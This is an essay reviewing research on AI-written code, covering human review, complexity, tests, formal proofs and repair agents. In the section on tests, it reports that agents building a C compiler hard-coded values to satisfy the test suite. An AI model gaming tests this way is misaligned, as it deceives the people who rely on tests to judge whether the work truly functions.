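| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI | 19% | 84% |

If the earlier shares describe early 2025, people were reviewing more than twice as many changes as before, but the number that no person reviewed had grown about ninefold, from 11% of the total to 32% of a total three times as large. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

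A written comment is some evidence that a reviewer read the change closely, but an approval without comment may follow a careful reading or none at all. These figures therefore show that people had fewer occasions to learn what was in the code, but not how much they understood. Reviewers also did not approve AI-written changes more readily than others. Among changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those with the AI label drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging.

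The share of changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly, which is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is little evidence of how well people understand the code, because a team can undo a change without knowing what was wrong with it. The measure also doesn't count faults that nobody has noticed. For example, nobody would have had a reason to undo anything because of Intrado's log counter until it reached 40 million.

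AI raised developers' output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older repositories the estimated increase was 12%, which could be due to chance. The company's oldest code dates from 2012 and uses different technology from the newer services, so age may not explain the difference. Still, the estimated gain was smaller in older code, which is the kind that worried Weizenbaum.

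Human review has held up better in open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the change's author reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, the same share as in early 2024. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for changes with traces of AI, but the gap vanished once the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few very active people may account for most of it. Among "fleet operators", people who direct many agents at once, the rate fell below 30%. Other people had reviewed only about half of that group's changes in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so agents don't explain all of the difference.

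Practitioners interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describe the same pressure. One said unreviewed changes had piled up because colleagues produced them faster than anyone checked them.

### From lines of code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) asked in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* how much of the extra code reaches users. They combined public records of more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub with data on their AI use, some of it from inside Microsoft, which owns GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Comparing them with developers from the same year would have been misleading, because many of those developers were probably using AI privately.

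Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, increased their output by very different amounts depending on what the researchers counted:

| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
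| Releases | 1.3 times |

If these averages are representative, developers wrote about 13 times as many lines per release as before. Some of those lines may have been machine-generated files or code developers soon deleted, so the amount of code a person would need to understand probably grew by less.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks. Their estimates imply that AI output is a poor substitute for the human effort that follows it, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. This remaining work limits the gain, as in Brooks's argument about accidental complexity.

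Understanding the code is probably part of that effort, but the study cannot show how large a part. A release may also be delayed while someone decides what customers want, and a team may put more into each release without releasing more often. In four app marketplaces, the researchers found more new apps, especially on Apple's App Store, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the first three months after release. They could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads.

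### Complexity in projects that adopted Cursor

Hao He of Carnegie Mellon University, who led the study of the company's order, had earlier led one on whether AI changes the structure of code, *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025). The researchers searched GitHub for the configuration files of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. They found 806 projects that had adopted it, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, and matched them with 1,380 similar projects that had not. They then subtracted the change in the comparison projects from the change in the adopters to cancel out trends affecting both groups.

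Adopters added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Averaged over the whole period, they added 29% more lines. Warnings from a program that scans code for likely faults rose by 30%, and cognitive complexity, the measure that Muñoz Barón and colleagues tested on readers, rose by 42%, and both of these increases lasted.

The complexity figure is a total for each project, so larger projects tend to score higher. In a second model that followed changes in project size more closely, Cursor raised complexity by about 9% and had no detectable effect on warnings. The main problem was therefore that projects had more code, and a smaller one was that the code was more complex for its size.

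The researchers also found that complexity slowed later work. But they estimated that complexity would have had to rise by about 300% to cancel out the gain from Cursor, so they suspect that many developers stopped using the tool. They could see that a project had a configuration file, but not how often anyone used Cursor. Half the projects had three contributors or fewer, and the AI models dated from 2024 and 2025.

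Studies of other projects have had mixed results. Niemeyer and Wessel (2026), in *GenAI's Hidden Cost*, compared trends in 1,091 Python projects before and after generative AI arrived. Technical debt in the code began to grow faster in small and medium projects. In large projects it stayed stable, while architectural problems shrank faster than before and design problems increased. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, found no change in the number of architectural flaws after Java projects adopted agents.

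Results on duplicated code conflict partly because researchers define duplication differently. GitClear and GitKraken, which sell tools to developers, studied 623 million code changes and reported that duplication had risen 81% from pre-AI levels, according to LeadDev. The two companies counted any five consecutive repeated lines as duplication. In the Cursor study, code usually had to repeat at least ten statements to count, and the estimated 7% increase could have been due to chance.

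Neither definition covers code that does the same job as existing code but is written differently. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) reports that agents often write a new function when the project already has a suitable one, and that reviewers respond to such changes neutrally or even favourably. A developer may later fix a bug in the original function without knowing that the agent's version has the same bug. A reviewer can catch the duplication only by knowing what else is in the project, which is part of what Naur meant by having the theory of a program.

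### Building on code that AI wrote

Borg and colleagues tested directly whether AI assistance affects how maintainable code is. Following a plan published as *Does Co-Development with AI Assistants Lead to More Maintainable Code?* (2024), they randomly assigned developers to extend code that others had written with or without AI assistants. The developers extending the code were not allowed to use AI. *Echoes of AI* (2025) reports no clear evidence that the AI-assisted code was easier to extend, and no sign that individual pieces of it were harder to maintain.

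This is compatible with the Cursor study because Borg's team compared solutions to the same task, whereas projects that adopted Cursor also grew faster. The team warns that large volumes of code are hard for people to maintain, whatever its quality. It also ran its experiment before current agents, when developers did much more of the work themselves.

Later experiments mostly use agents as the maintainers. In *Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?*, four AI models completed 1 to 13 percentage points fewer tasks when they built on an agent's code than on a person's. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, looked for the reason. They took 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent made each of the second and third changes twice, once starting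 from the developers' earlier code and once from its own.

Agents completed 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they started from their own code than when they started from the developers' code. In one sequence, an agent's first change split the input into lines incorrectly. The agent reused the faulty logic in its next task and failed, but it solved the same task when it started from the developers' version.

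Two-thirds of the agent-made starting points already failed hidden tests for earlier changes. When Pan and colleagues looked only at starting points that passed those tests, and left out tasks the agent had already solved by accident, the disadvantage disappeared. The agents were struggling with inherited bugs rather than with code that was hard to build on. But half the projects had fewer than 1,750 lines, and three changes are too few to show what happens over years. An agent's success also doesn't show whether a person could follow the code.

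Developers can get agents to write simpler code by telling them which functions to simplify. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026), agents extended their own programs through several rounds of new requirements. After each change, they received an automatic message identifying any changed function with a McCabe score above 6, with a request to simplify it. When agents received only a general reminder, functions scoring above 10 accounted for between 5% and 70% of a program's complexity, depending on the AI model. With the specific messages, that share fell almost to zero, and the researchers detected no effect on whether the programs worked.

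Much of the improvement came from splitting large functions into small ones. When Chapados and colleagues merged functions that the program used only once, only 8 to 18% of the improvement remained for three of the four models. Someone reading the program might still have to follow the same decisions, spread across more functions. But the total number of branches also fell by 14 to 21%, so the agents did more than rearrange the code. The researchers did not ask anyone to read either version.

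Who directs the agents probably matters too. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) found that an experienced programmer could produce high-quality software with them, although the programs sometimes hung. The only crashes in the AI-written software came from older libraries it relied on. The paper suggests that people could use agents to maintain software without knowing how the code works. But the programs' reliability is not evidence that these people could repair them if the agents failed.

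### How long agents' code lasts

Several researchers have measured how soon code is changed after it is added, since code that needs constant correction should not last long. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' code changed more over time than people's. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) shows how much such results depend on method. It followed 854,139 lines that people and agents had added to 215 open-source projects, and analysed them in 88 ways.

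Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code under almost every method. For Devin, an agent that works alone, the result depended on the statistical method. When every line was treated as independent, 15 of 22 analyses comparing code across projects found that people or agents changed Devin's code sooner than human code. But this method counts the replacement of a 5,000-line file as 5,000 pieces of evidence, even though it was a single decision. When Rahman and colleagues allowed for lines in the same project changing together, only 3 of the 22 analyses found a difference, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random. An earlier finding that agents' code needs more bug fixes also depended on how researchers decided which changes were fixes.

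Coding agents differ, which complicates any general verdict. According to *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), Claude Code typically nests code four levels deep, compared with three for people and the other agents. The typical change by Codex, Devin or a person contains no explanatory comments, whereas Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code usually include some.

Even a perfect measure of how long code survives would not show whether engineers understand it. A line may last because it is correct or because engineers are afraid to change it. In the review of practitioners' writing, engineers described avoiding parts of a system they no longer trusted, and the code in those parts would appear very durable.

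### Outages that managers link to AI

In October 2026 the debugging company Undo published a survey of 300 senior engineering managers at large US and British companies. Of these managers, 81% said that in the previous six months their organisation had suffered an incident or outage linked to its use of AI coding tools (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *AI code causes real world production outages*). The managers said their engineers spent 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code. They estimated that 35% of AI-generated code went into use before the engineers fully understood it.

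Undo paid for the survey, and the research firm Coleman Parkes carried it out, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). Undo sells tools for finding the causes of software failures, so it gains if managers worry about debugging. That doesn't make the managers' answers false, but even honest answers could not show that AI caused the problems they reported.

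The survey did not compare these companies with similar ones that don't use AI, and a large company may have many incidents in six months. Suppose AI writes a quarter of a company's changes, and those changes are as safe as the rest. If the company has six incidents, each caused by a single change, the chance that at least one involves AI-written code is 1 − 0.75⁶, or 82%. So we might expect the survey's 81% even if AI code were no more dangerous than human code.

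The debugging figure has a similar weakness because the managers gave no figure for the years before AI. Developers were already spending more than half their time trying to understand programs when Xia's team recorded them in 2018. Managers are also badly placed to judge what their engineers understand. But 79% of those surveyed said their release cycles were no faster than before AI, which is consistent with stronger evidence from Demirer and colleagues, who measured a small increase in releases.

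Investigators' accounts of individual outages could be more informative than a survey if they recorded whether a person or an AI wrote the faulty code. Amazon did not blame AI-written code in its account of its October 2025 outage, nor did Microsoft in its account of its November 2026 outage. A single report attributing an outage to AI-written code would show that such failures happen, but not that they are more common than failures in code people wrote.

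### Tracing failures back to reviews

The studies agree that AI has increased the amount of code much faster than the number of people reading it or the number of releases. They also suggest that projects become more complex mainly because they have more code. They conflict on whether AI-written code is worse than human-written code of the same size, and the answer seems to vary with the agent, the task and the method of counting.

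*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026) describes a way to isolate AI's effect on code structure. Agents would repeat the recorded changes in a project's history, and the researchers would compare how technical debt grows from release to release in the human and agent versions. Both versions would have to meet the same requirements, so neither could look simpler just because it did less. But the comparison would not show whether it matters that people read less of the code.

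A company like the one He studied could find that out. It already lets many changes through without human review, so it could choose at random which low-risk changes a person must read and comment on. For every later incident, it would record which change was responsible, whether AI wrote it, whether anyone had read it, and how long engineers took to find the cause. The trial would have to run for a year or more, because some faults stay hidden for months. The company would also have to count incidents per change, so that it didn't mistake the effect of making more changes for a decline in quality.

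If unread changes caused no more incidents than reviewed ones and their faults took no longer to diagnose, the company could reasonably stop reading changes of that kind. If only diagnosis took much longer, human review would be worth keeping for what the people on call learn from it, even where it catches few bugs.

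## Whether machine explanations, tests and proofs can replace human understanding

A team that cannot read all its code has to rely on AI explanations, tests, proofs that the code meets a specification, or an AI that diagnoses and repairs the running system. With all four, someone still has to decide what the system should do, but they differ in how much other work they leave to people.

### Explanations that sound right

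A language model's description of a program can be fluent even when it is wrong. *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming* (2026) found that Codex, an early OpenAI model (not the coding agent of the same name), explained code correctly 67.2% of the time. Today's models read code much better, but readers may check their explanations less.

Good writing can hide a mistake. *Writing Better Software Explanations* (2026) cites research by Kabir and colleagues in which AI answers to Stack Overflow questions often contained errors, yet people could still prefer them because they were well written. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested whether models could judge if code met its requirements. The models sometimes gave a wrong verdict with a persuasive explanation that did not justify it, and more elaborate prompts could make this worse.

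Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested whether explanations help people catch such mistakes. They showed 86 Python programmers ten small functions each. Each function came with an AI-written assertion, a line of code that checks a result and raises an error if the result is wrong. Some of the assertions were incorrect, and the programmers had to identify them.

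One function returned the items that two lists had in common, each item once. Its assertion was wrong because it compared the result with a list that still contained repeats. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function correctly returned a single 1, but the assertion required two.

The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones, about what guessing would achieve. They were equally confident about both. Comments explaining the assertions did not improve their judgments overall. Inaccurate or incomplete comments lowered the odds of a right answer by 42% compared with accurate ones. They also raised people's confidence to 4.25 out of 5, from 3.99 with no comment. In a follow-up study, ten programmers thought aloud as they worked. They often checked each part of an assertion against the function's documentation, which may be why they missed errors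 in the logic.

The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The comments were fixed text, whereas a developer today can question an AI about its explanation. The experiment is therefore better evidence about readers than about current models. It suggests that people need a way to check an explanation besides reading it carefully.

Researchers know even less about how long understanding gained this way lasts. In the trial by Contractor and Reyes, people who had studied with AI kept most of their gain for a week, but they were preparing for a test, not maintaining a program. Oertel and colleagues consulted a review of 95 experiments on code comprehension and found none that measured how well people understood code they had written themselves.

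A useful study would have developers learn a program from AI explanations, wait three months, and then predict without AI what the program would do in cases the explanations did not cover. If they did as well as colleagues who had studied the code, the explanations would have given them lasting understanding. A plausible explanation is enough for a script whose output anyone can check immediately.

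### Tests that share the program's mistake

Suppose a program treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year. It gives the right answer for every year from 1901 to 2099, so a team could test all 199 of those years without a failure. The program is wrong about 2100, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. Someone who knows that rule would find the fault with a single test.

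If the same AI writes a program and its tests, whether the tests catch a mistake depends on why the AI made it. An AI that overlooked the fact that 2100 is not a leap year may remember it when writing the tests. But if it has the leap-year rule wrong, it will write a test that expects a 29 February in 2100. The faulty program will pass that test, and a correct one would fail it. In a talk for reliability engineers, *From Vibes to Outages*, Sylvain Kalache (2025) listed AI-generated tests that mirror flawed logic among the problems of AI-assisted development.

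A test can also be too weak to catch serious errors. Kaufman and Murali describe an AI-written check for a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given distance. The check examined only "yes" answers, so a function that always answered "no" would pass. It also ignored pairs of equal numbers, which are the closest possible pairs.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, came close to measuring this problem. They gave AI models a written requirement and a C program that might not meet it, and asked for formal conditions that the program should satisfy. Of the 1,403 programs, 903 were wrong, so conditions that matched the requirement should have rejected them. Sometimes the models wrote conditions too weak to expose the fault, or copied the faulty behaviour into the conditions.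 More careful prompting did not fully prevent these errors. People had written the programs, so the study shows that a model can be misled by another author's mistake. A model that checks its own program may also repeat its own misunderstanding of the requirement.

*Intent Formalization* (2026) reports that AI-written checks caught one in eight real bugs in a collection from large Java projects, including some that an older automatic tool had missed. That makes them a useful addition to other tests, though the result comes from earlier AI models.

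Tests that the agent didn't write itself are safer, but it can still write code that passes them without doing the task. Leonardo de Moura's *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) says that the C compiler built by Carlini's agents contains hard-coded values to satisfy its test suite. Hiding some tests from the agent, as StrongDM does, makes this harder.

Engineers can measure a set of tests by planting faults in the program and counting how many the tests catch. This method can't show whether the tests would detect missing code, because engineers can only plant faults in code that exists. If someone changed "four" to "five" in the leap-year program, the tests for 1901 to 2099 would catch the change, so they would score very well despite missing the century rule. A better trial would add tests written by people who know the subject but haven't seen the program, and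 count the new faults they find. Tests can replace reading the code where those new faults are few and users can report the rest before much harm is done, as with the layout of a web page.

### What a proof of sorting proves

A proof can cover every year at once, including 2100. In formal verification, somebody writes a specification in a mathematical language, and a computer checks a proof that the program meets it for every possible input. The difficulty moves to the specification, as even a program that sorts numbers shows:

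| Specification | Outputs it allows for the input 3, 1, 3 |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | 1, 3, 3, but also 7, 8, 9 or an empty list |
| It is in order and has the same values as the input | 1, 3, 3, but also 1, 3 |
| It is in order and has each value the same number of times as the input | Only 1, 3, 3 |

A program that always returns an empty list meets the first specification, and its proof is very short. The third specification rules out every wrong answer but does not require the program to finish quickly. It also does not establish whether anyone wanted the smallest number first. If the numbers are the minutes that emergency callers have waited, and dispatchers answer from the top of the list, a sorting program proved correct would put the newest caller first.

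AI models make mistakes of this kind. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes an AI-written specification for a function that swaps uppercase and lowercase letters. The specification covered only lowercase letters and required only that the result be an uppercase letter, so a function that turned "a" into "Q" would have met it. The verifier accepted this specification, and also accepted one with no requirements at all.

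A specification can also be too strict. In *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), an AI wrote a specification for a function that finds the longest string in a list. For a list containing "a" twice, the specification required the second "a" to come no later than the first, which no program can satisfy. This mistake is less dangerous because the proof fails and somebody has to find out why, whereas a weak specification lets a bad program through without warning.

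### How quickly AI learned to write proofs

Proof used to take too much work to be practical for most software. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. Proving its 8,700 lines of code correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, about 23 for each line of code.

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine AI models thousands of specifications and asked for a program and a proof that it met the specification. At least one model succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools find much of the proof automatically. The figure was 44% in Verus, which checks programs in the language Rust, and 27% in Lean, where whoever writes the proof usually has to supply more of the argument.

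*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems needed to verify 1,007 short Rust programs. The run took about 35 hours, and the median proof cost $1.20. When the benchmark's creators tested earlier models, the best verified 13.95% of the programs at the first attempt. Serbanuta and colleagues used their own verifier and allowed repeated attempts, so the figures are not directly comparable. But with the original tool, Opus 5.5 failed on only one of the 50 problems with the longest proofs, so most of the gain probably came from the model. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), agents without special tools solved 93 to 100 of another 100 verification tasks.

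Larger programs were harder to prove correct, at least for the models of mid-2026. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write and prove the code for 43 multi-module projects. The best agent, based on GPT-5.5, met 87.3% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 projects in the 90 minutes allowed for each. Its unfinished projects often needed a shared set of intermediate results that the agent had not worked out. In five cases, agents replaced an efficient method with a slower one that was easier to prove correct, which the specifications allowed because they set no requirements for speed.

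Writing the specification is now often the weaker step. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) used AI agents to audit a benchmark of 161 small problems and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of them. People had written these specifications, and the benchmark's creators accepted every finding. On problems without such defects, the agents succeeded up to 96.2% of the time. AI can evidently help find errors in specifications, but someone who knew what each problem was supposed to mean still had to confirm them.

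### Kleppmann's and de Moura's case for proof

In *AI will make formal verification go mainstream*, Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, gives three reasons for his prediction. He expects AI to write proofs without human help soon, which will make them much cheaper. Reviewing AI-written code by hand uses up much of the time the AI saved, but people could use proved code without looking at it. And language models produce plausible nonsense, which a proof checker can reject.

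De Moura, who created Lean, adds that engineers would spend their time deciding exactly what a system must do. A slow program that is obviously correct can serve as the specification for a fast one. For sorting, the slow program could repeatedly take the smallest remaining number. An AI would then write a faster program and prove that the two always give the same answer. People would need to understand only the slow program, which would preserve the kind of understanding Dijkstra wanted.

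De Moura also argues that verified components can be combined safely because each comes with a proof against a shared specification, but this holds only for what the specification covers. In Leveson's aviation example, proving the flaps and the stall warning correct would not have made the warning come earlier unless someone had thought to require a timely warning while the flaps were moving. De Moura acknowledges that people must decide what "correct" means, and argues that a public specification at least lets others inspect that decision.

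His main example is a version of zlib, a widely used compression program, that AI agents wrote in Lean. The agents proved that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. That theorem would also hold for a program that simply returned its input unchanged, but such a program would fail zlib's existing tests, which the agents had also run.

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes describes using an AI agent to run the verified program on more than 105 million unusual inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, an impressive result for software of this kind. But it crashed the archive reader, which had no proofs, with a 156-byte file that claimed to contain several exabytes of data. It also found a memory error in the supporting code that every Lean program relies on. To a user, either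 fault would have looked like a failure of the verified program.

The proof checker can be wrong too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. Lean accepted it because of a bug in its kernel, the small program that checks proofs. Developers issued a fix an hour after receiving a report, according to the postmortem quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed another Lean bug that made a bogus proof appear valid. Slides from Lean (2026) recommend running several independently written kernels, since a bug in one will usually make it disagree with the others. A team can therefore reduce this risk without understanding the proof, but it has to understand a specification to find mistakes in it.

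### When experts must interpret a result

A correct result can still leave people unsure what to do. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with an AI model. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other works on a version of AES, a very widely used encryption method, with fewer rounds of scrambling than the standard one.

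Anthropic reports that neither attack affects any system now in use. A computer-checked proof that the attacks work would not be enough to establish this, because someone also has to know which encryption methods people have deployed and how the full version of AES differs from the shortened one.

Proof can replace reading the code when people can state the task precisely and the task seldom changes, as with compression, sorting and much of cryptography. To test a specification, a team could ask outsiders, including AI agents, to write the most useless program that satisfies it. If someone submits a program as useless as a sorter that always returns an empty list, the specification needs more work. Proof helps much less with a system like Horizon, where people disputed what the records meant and who should answer for a shortfall.

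### AI that repairs running systems

Many failures come from something nobody specified, so engineers also need a way to respond to failures in running systems. An AI agent can read a system's logs, measurements and recent changes, suggest a cause and, with permission, restart a machine or undo a change. Google's *AI in SRE* describes agents that the company is developing for complex on-call work. It also describes tools that add context to alerts, which might have helped Intrado's night staff understand their alarms.

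There is little good public evidence of how well these agents perform. Budichenko's conference slides cite a test on 335 real failures from three companies' systems, in which the best agent found the right cause 11.34% of the time. That agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the score is weak evidence of how well agents perform in December 2026. The models' explanations sounded confident whether they were right or wrong, and more accurate models might still have this problem.

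Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, has used Claude on the company's incidents. According to a summary by daily.dev, he found it excellent at searching logs, and it caught a fraud case that people would have missed. But it often mistook correlation for cause. When a cache failed and a language model had to repeat work, Claude diagnosed a shortage of capacity. The mistake is understandable, since servers that repeat work look overloaded, but adding servers would not have fixed the cache. Claude's reports on past incidents were readable but missed the underlying causes, and it lacked the historical knowledge of long-serving engineers.

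Companies are nevertheless building products around this idea. An InfoQ talk on Claude and incident response mentions at least ten companies whose entire pitch is some version of it.

In Maestro's podcast *AI Fails Like We Do* (July 2026), Kalache, who works at the incident-management company Rootly, imagined an engineer looking up who wrote a broken service and asking that person for help. The records still list a name, but that person may have prompted an AI to write the code and never learned how it works. If an AI also handled the incidents, engineers would lose another chance to learn.

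InfoQ (2026) uses the term "leftover principle" for what happens when AI takes the easy work and leaves people the hard work, an idea that closely follows Bainbridge's argument about automation. Suppose ten engineers share 100 incidents a year, and an AI takes over the easiest 90. Each engineer then handles one incident a year instead of ten, and it is a hard one. Great Circle (2026) points out that someone who worked on a service last week may notice an oddity that a colleague relying on AI would miss. PagerDuty, which sells on-call software, also expects engineers to lose the practice on easy incidents that keeps them familiar with their systems.

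These are predictions, though the accountants who lost their skills while a program did their work show that such a decline can happen. A company could test them by having every engineer in some teams take turns handling a random fifth of routine incidents without the AI, while in other teams the AI handled them all. After a year, both groups would repair the same staged failures with the AI switched off. The company could stop worrying about lost practice if both groups did equally well, but if the first group did much better, the company would know how much practice to preserve.

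### Systems that seldom fail

A repair agent's record can justify trust only if it is long enough. If an agent makes a harmful repair in one incident out of 1,000, the chance that it handles *n* incidents without causing harm is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% only when *n* reaches about 3,000. A large website may have that many small incidents in a few years, but a 911 network may go years without a serious failure, and the next one may be unlike any before it.

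Combining substitutes for human understanding can catch more faults. If tests, a proof and an AI reviewer each missed one fault in ten, independently of one another, together they would miss one in 1,000. But if the same model wrote the program, the tests and the specification from the same misreading of the requirements, the tests, the proof and the reviewer could all miss the same fault. Before relying on such a combination, a team should therefore check which faults the methods all miss, as well as how many each one misses.

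For systems that can cause serious harm before anyone corrects them, people also need a response that works even when they don't know the cause. In the 911 outage, switching calls to Miami would have been such a response. An operator of a similar network could practice this switch in unannounced drills, with the AI tools turned off, and measure how long it takes for calls to get through.

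## Whether AI models inside software are opaque in a new way

An operator can switch emergency calls to another centre without knowing what went wrong, and engineers can then look for the fault in the code. If the faulty part is a trained AI model, there may be no faulty line of code to find. Companies use such models to sort email, assess loans and answer customers, so this matters even to a team that writes all its code by hand.

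### Two spam filters

Here is a small spam filter of the traditional kind:

```
def is_spam(msg):
    score = 0
    if msg.sender not in msg.contacts: score += 2
    if "prize" in msg.text: score += 3
    if msg.links > 5: score += 2
    return score >= 5
```

Suppose a school that isn't in a parent's contacts emails the parent about a raffle prize they have won. The message scores 5 and goes to the spam folder. An engineer can find the two rules responsible, and whoever wrote them could explain that swindlers are usually strangers and often promise prizes. If the engineer lowers the score for "prize" to 2, the change can affect only messages that contain that word.

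The simplest learned filters also add up points, but a training program sets the points. It goes through perhaps a million messages that people have marked as spam or wanted, and adjusts the points for each of 50,000 words until the totals separate the two groups as well as possible. An engineer can still read the result, even though nobody chose the points. "Prize" might have 2.1 points, while "Tuesday" might have −0.7, which counts in a message's favour, because most messages containing it were wanted.

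A large neural network is much harder to read. It turns the message into lists of numbers, then repeatedly combines them with billions of stored numbers called weights. No weight stands for a rule about prizes, and in the usual design most of the weights take part in judging every message. A model with seven billion weights does roughly 14 billion multiplications and additions for each word or piece of a word, so a message of 300 pieces takes about 4.2 trillion. An engineer could check any of these calculations, but checking all of them at one per second would take more than 130,000 years and still wouldn't explain why the message counted as spam.

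| What an engineer can do | Written rules | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Each rule, with a purpose its author could state | Every weight, but none has a stated purpose |
| Trace | The few rules a message triggered | Every calculation, but there are trillions |
| Change | One rule, affecting only the messages it covers | The training examples or the weights, possibly affecting any message |

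To let the raffle email through, the engineer could add similar messages to the training examples, mark them as wanted and train the network again. The new version might also let through more lottery scams, and the engineer would have to test it on a large collection of messages to find out.

People choose a neural network's design, its training examples and what counts as success, so an inspector can examine those choices, as Kroll recommends. But the reasons for those choices apply to the model as a whole. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* uses a common description of language models as "grown, not built", which also fits Hillis's evolved sorting programs. Programs that nobody designed in detail are therefore not new, but until recently few ordinary products contained one.

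### Burrell's three sources of opacity

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity in systems that classify and rank people or things, such as spam filters. First, companies and governments may keep a system secret on purpose. Second, most people lack the skill to read code. Third, learning algorithms are opaque because of how they work and the scale at which they become useful.

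Each source of opacity needs a different remedy. Disclosure deals with secrecy, and experts can make up for other people's lack of skill. But an expert with full access to a neural network still faces trillions of calculations. Scale matters because a spam filter that had learned scores for only 20 words would be easy to understand, though it probably wouldn't catch spam very well.

Secrecy and lack of skill are as old as commercial software, and people can blame a learned model for opacity that secrecy caused. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to identify people who might be committing fraud. In 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind it violated the European Convention on Human Rights. According to *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022), the court objected that the law gave no information about which facts could justify concluding that someone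 was a higher risk. The government could have published that information no matter how the system worked.

Only the opacity that comes from learning at scale is new in kind, mainly because nobody can say what each weight in a neural network represents, whereas the programmers of a simulation can usually say what each equation in it represents. The number of steps is less new, since Humphreys had already described scientific simulations with too many steps for anyone to follow.

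### Changing anything changes everything

A learned model can also make the ordinary code around it harder to manage. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) draws on experience at Google to argue that machine learning systems are quick to build but very expensive to maintain. One reason, which the paper calls the "Changing Anything Changes Everything" principle, is that a model learns from all its inputs together, so none of them is truly independent of the others.

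Suppose a spam filter gets each message's language from a separate module, which often misidentifies the strings of random letters that spammers send as Finnish. Trained on British users' email, the filter learns to treat Finnish as a strong sign of spam. Another team then repairs the module so that it reports random letters as "unknown". The repair makes the filter worse, because the filter never learned to treat "unknown" as a sign of spam. Random letters now get through, and the filter still blocks real messages in Finnish.

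This defeats information hiding, because the filter depends on behaviour outside the language module's specified interface. Training fitted the filter to what the module actually does, including its mistakes. Programmers also come to depend on quirks in one another's code, but they often leave some sign of it that an engineer can search for, whereas the filter's dependence exists only in the weights.

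The team could train a second model to let through Finnish messages that the first one wrongly blocks. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* calls this a correction cascade and warns that it can make further improvement almost impossible. The second model is trained around the first one's mistakes, so fixing those mistakes may make the overall result worse. The paper also describes hidden feedback loops, in which systems influence one another's training data. For example, if a company trains its fraud detector on email that the spam filter let through, any change to the filter alters what the detector learns.

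"Everything" is an exaggeration, since many changes to a model make little difference to most of its results. A team can also put the model behind a narrow interface that accepts a message and returns a verdict, so that colleagues can ignore what is inside, as they would with any module. But the interface can't guarantee that the verdict will be right. The team can only report how often the model has been right on past email, which may not resemble future email.

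### Finding features and tracing their effects

Anyone who has a model's weights can record everything that happens inside it and rerun it with one thing changed as often as they like. Interpretability researchers use this access to look for parts of the calculation that people can understand.

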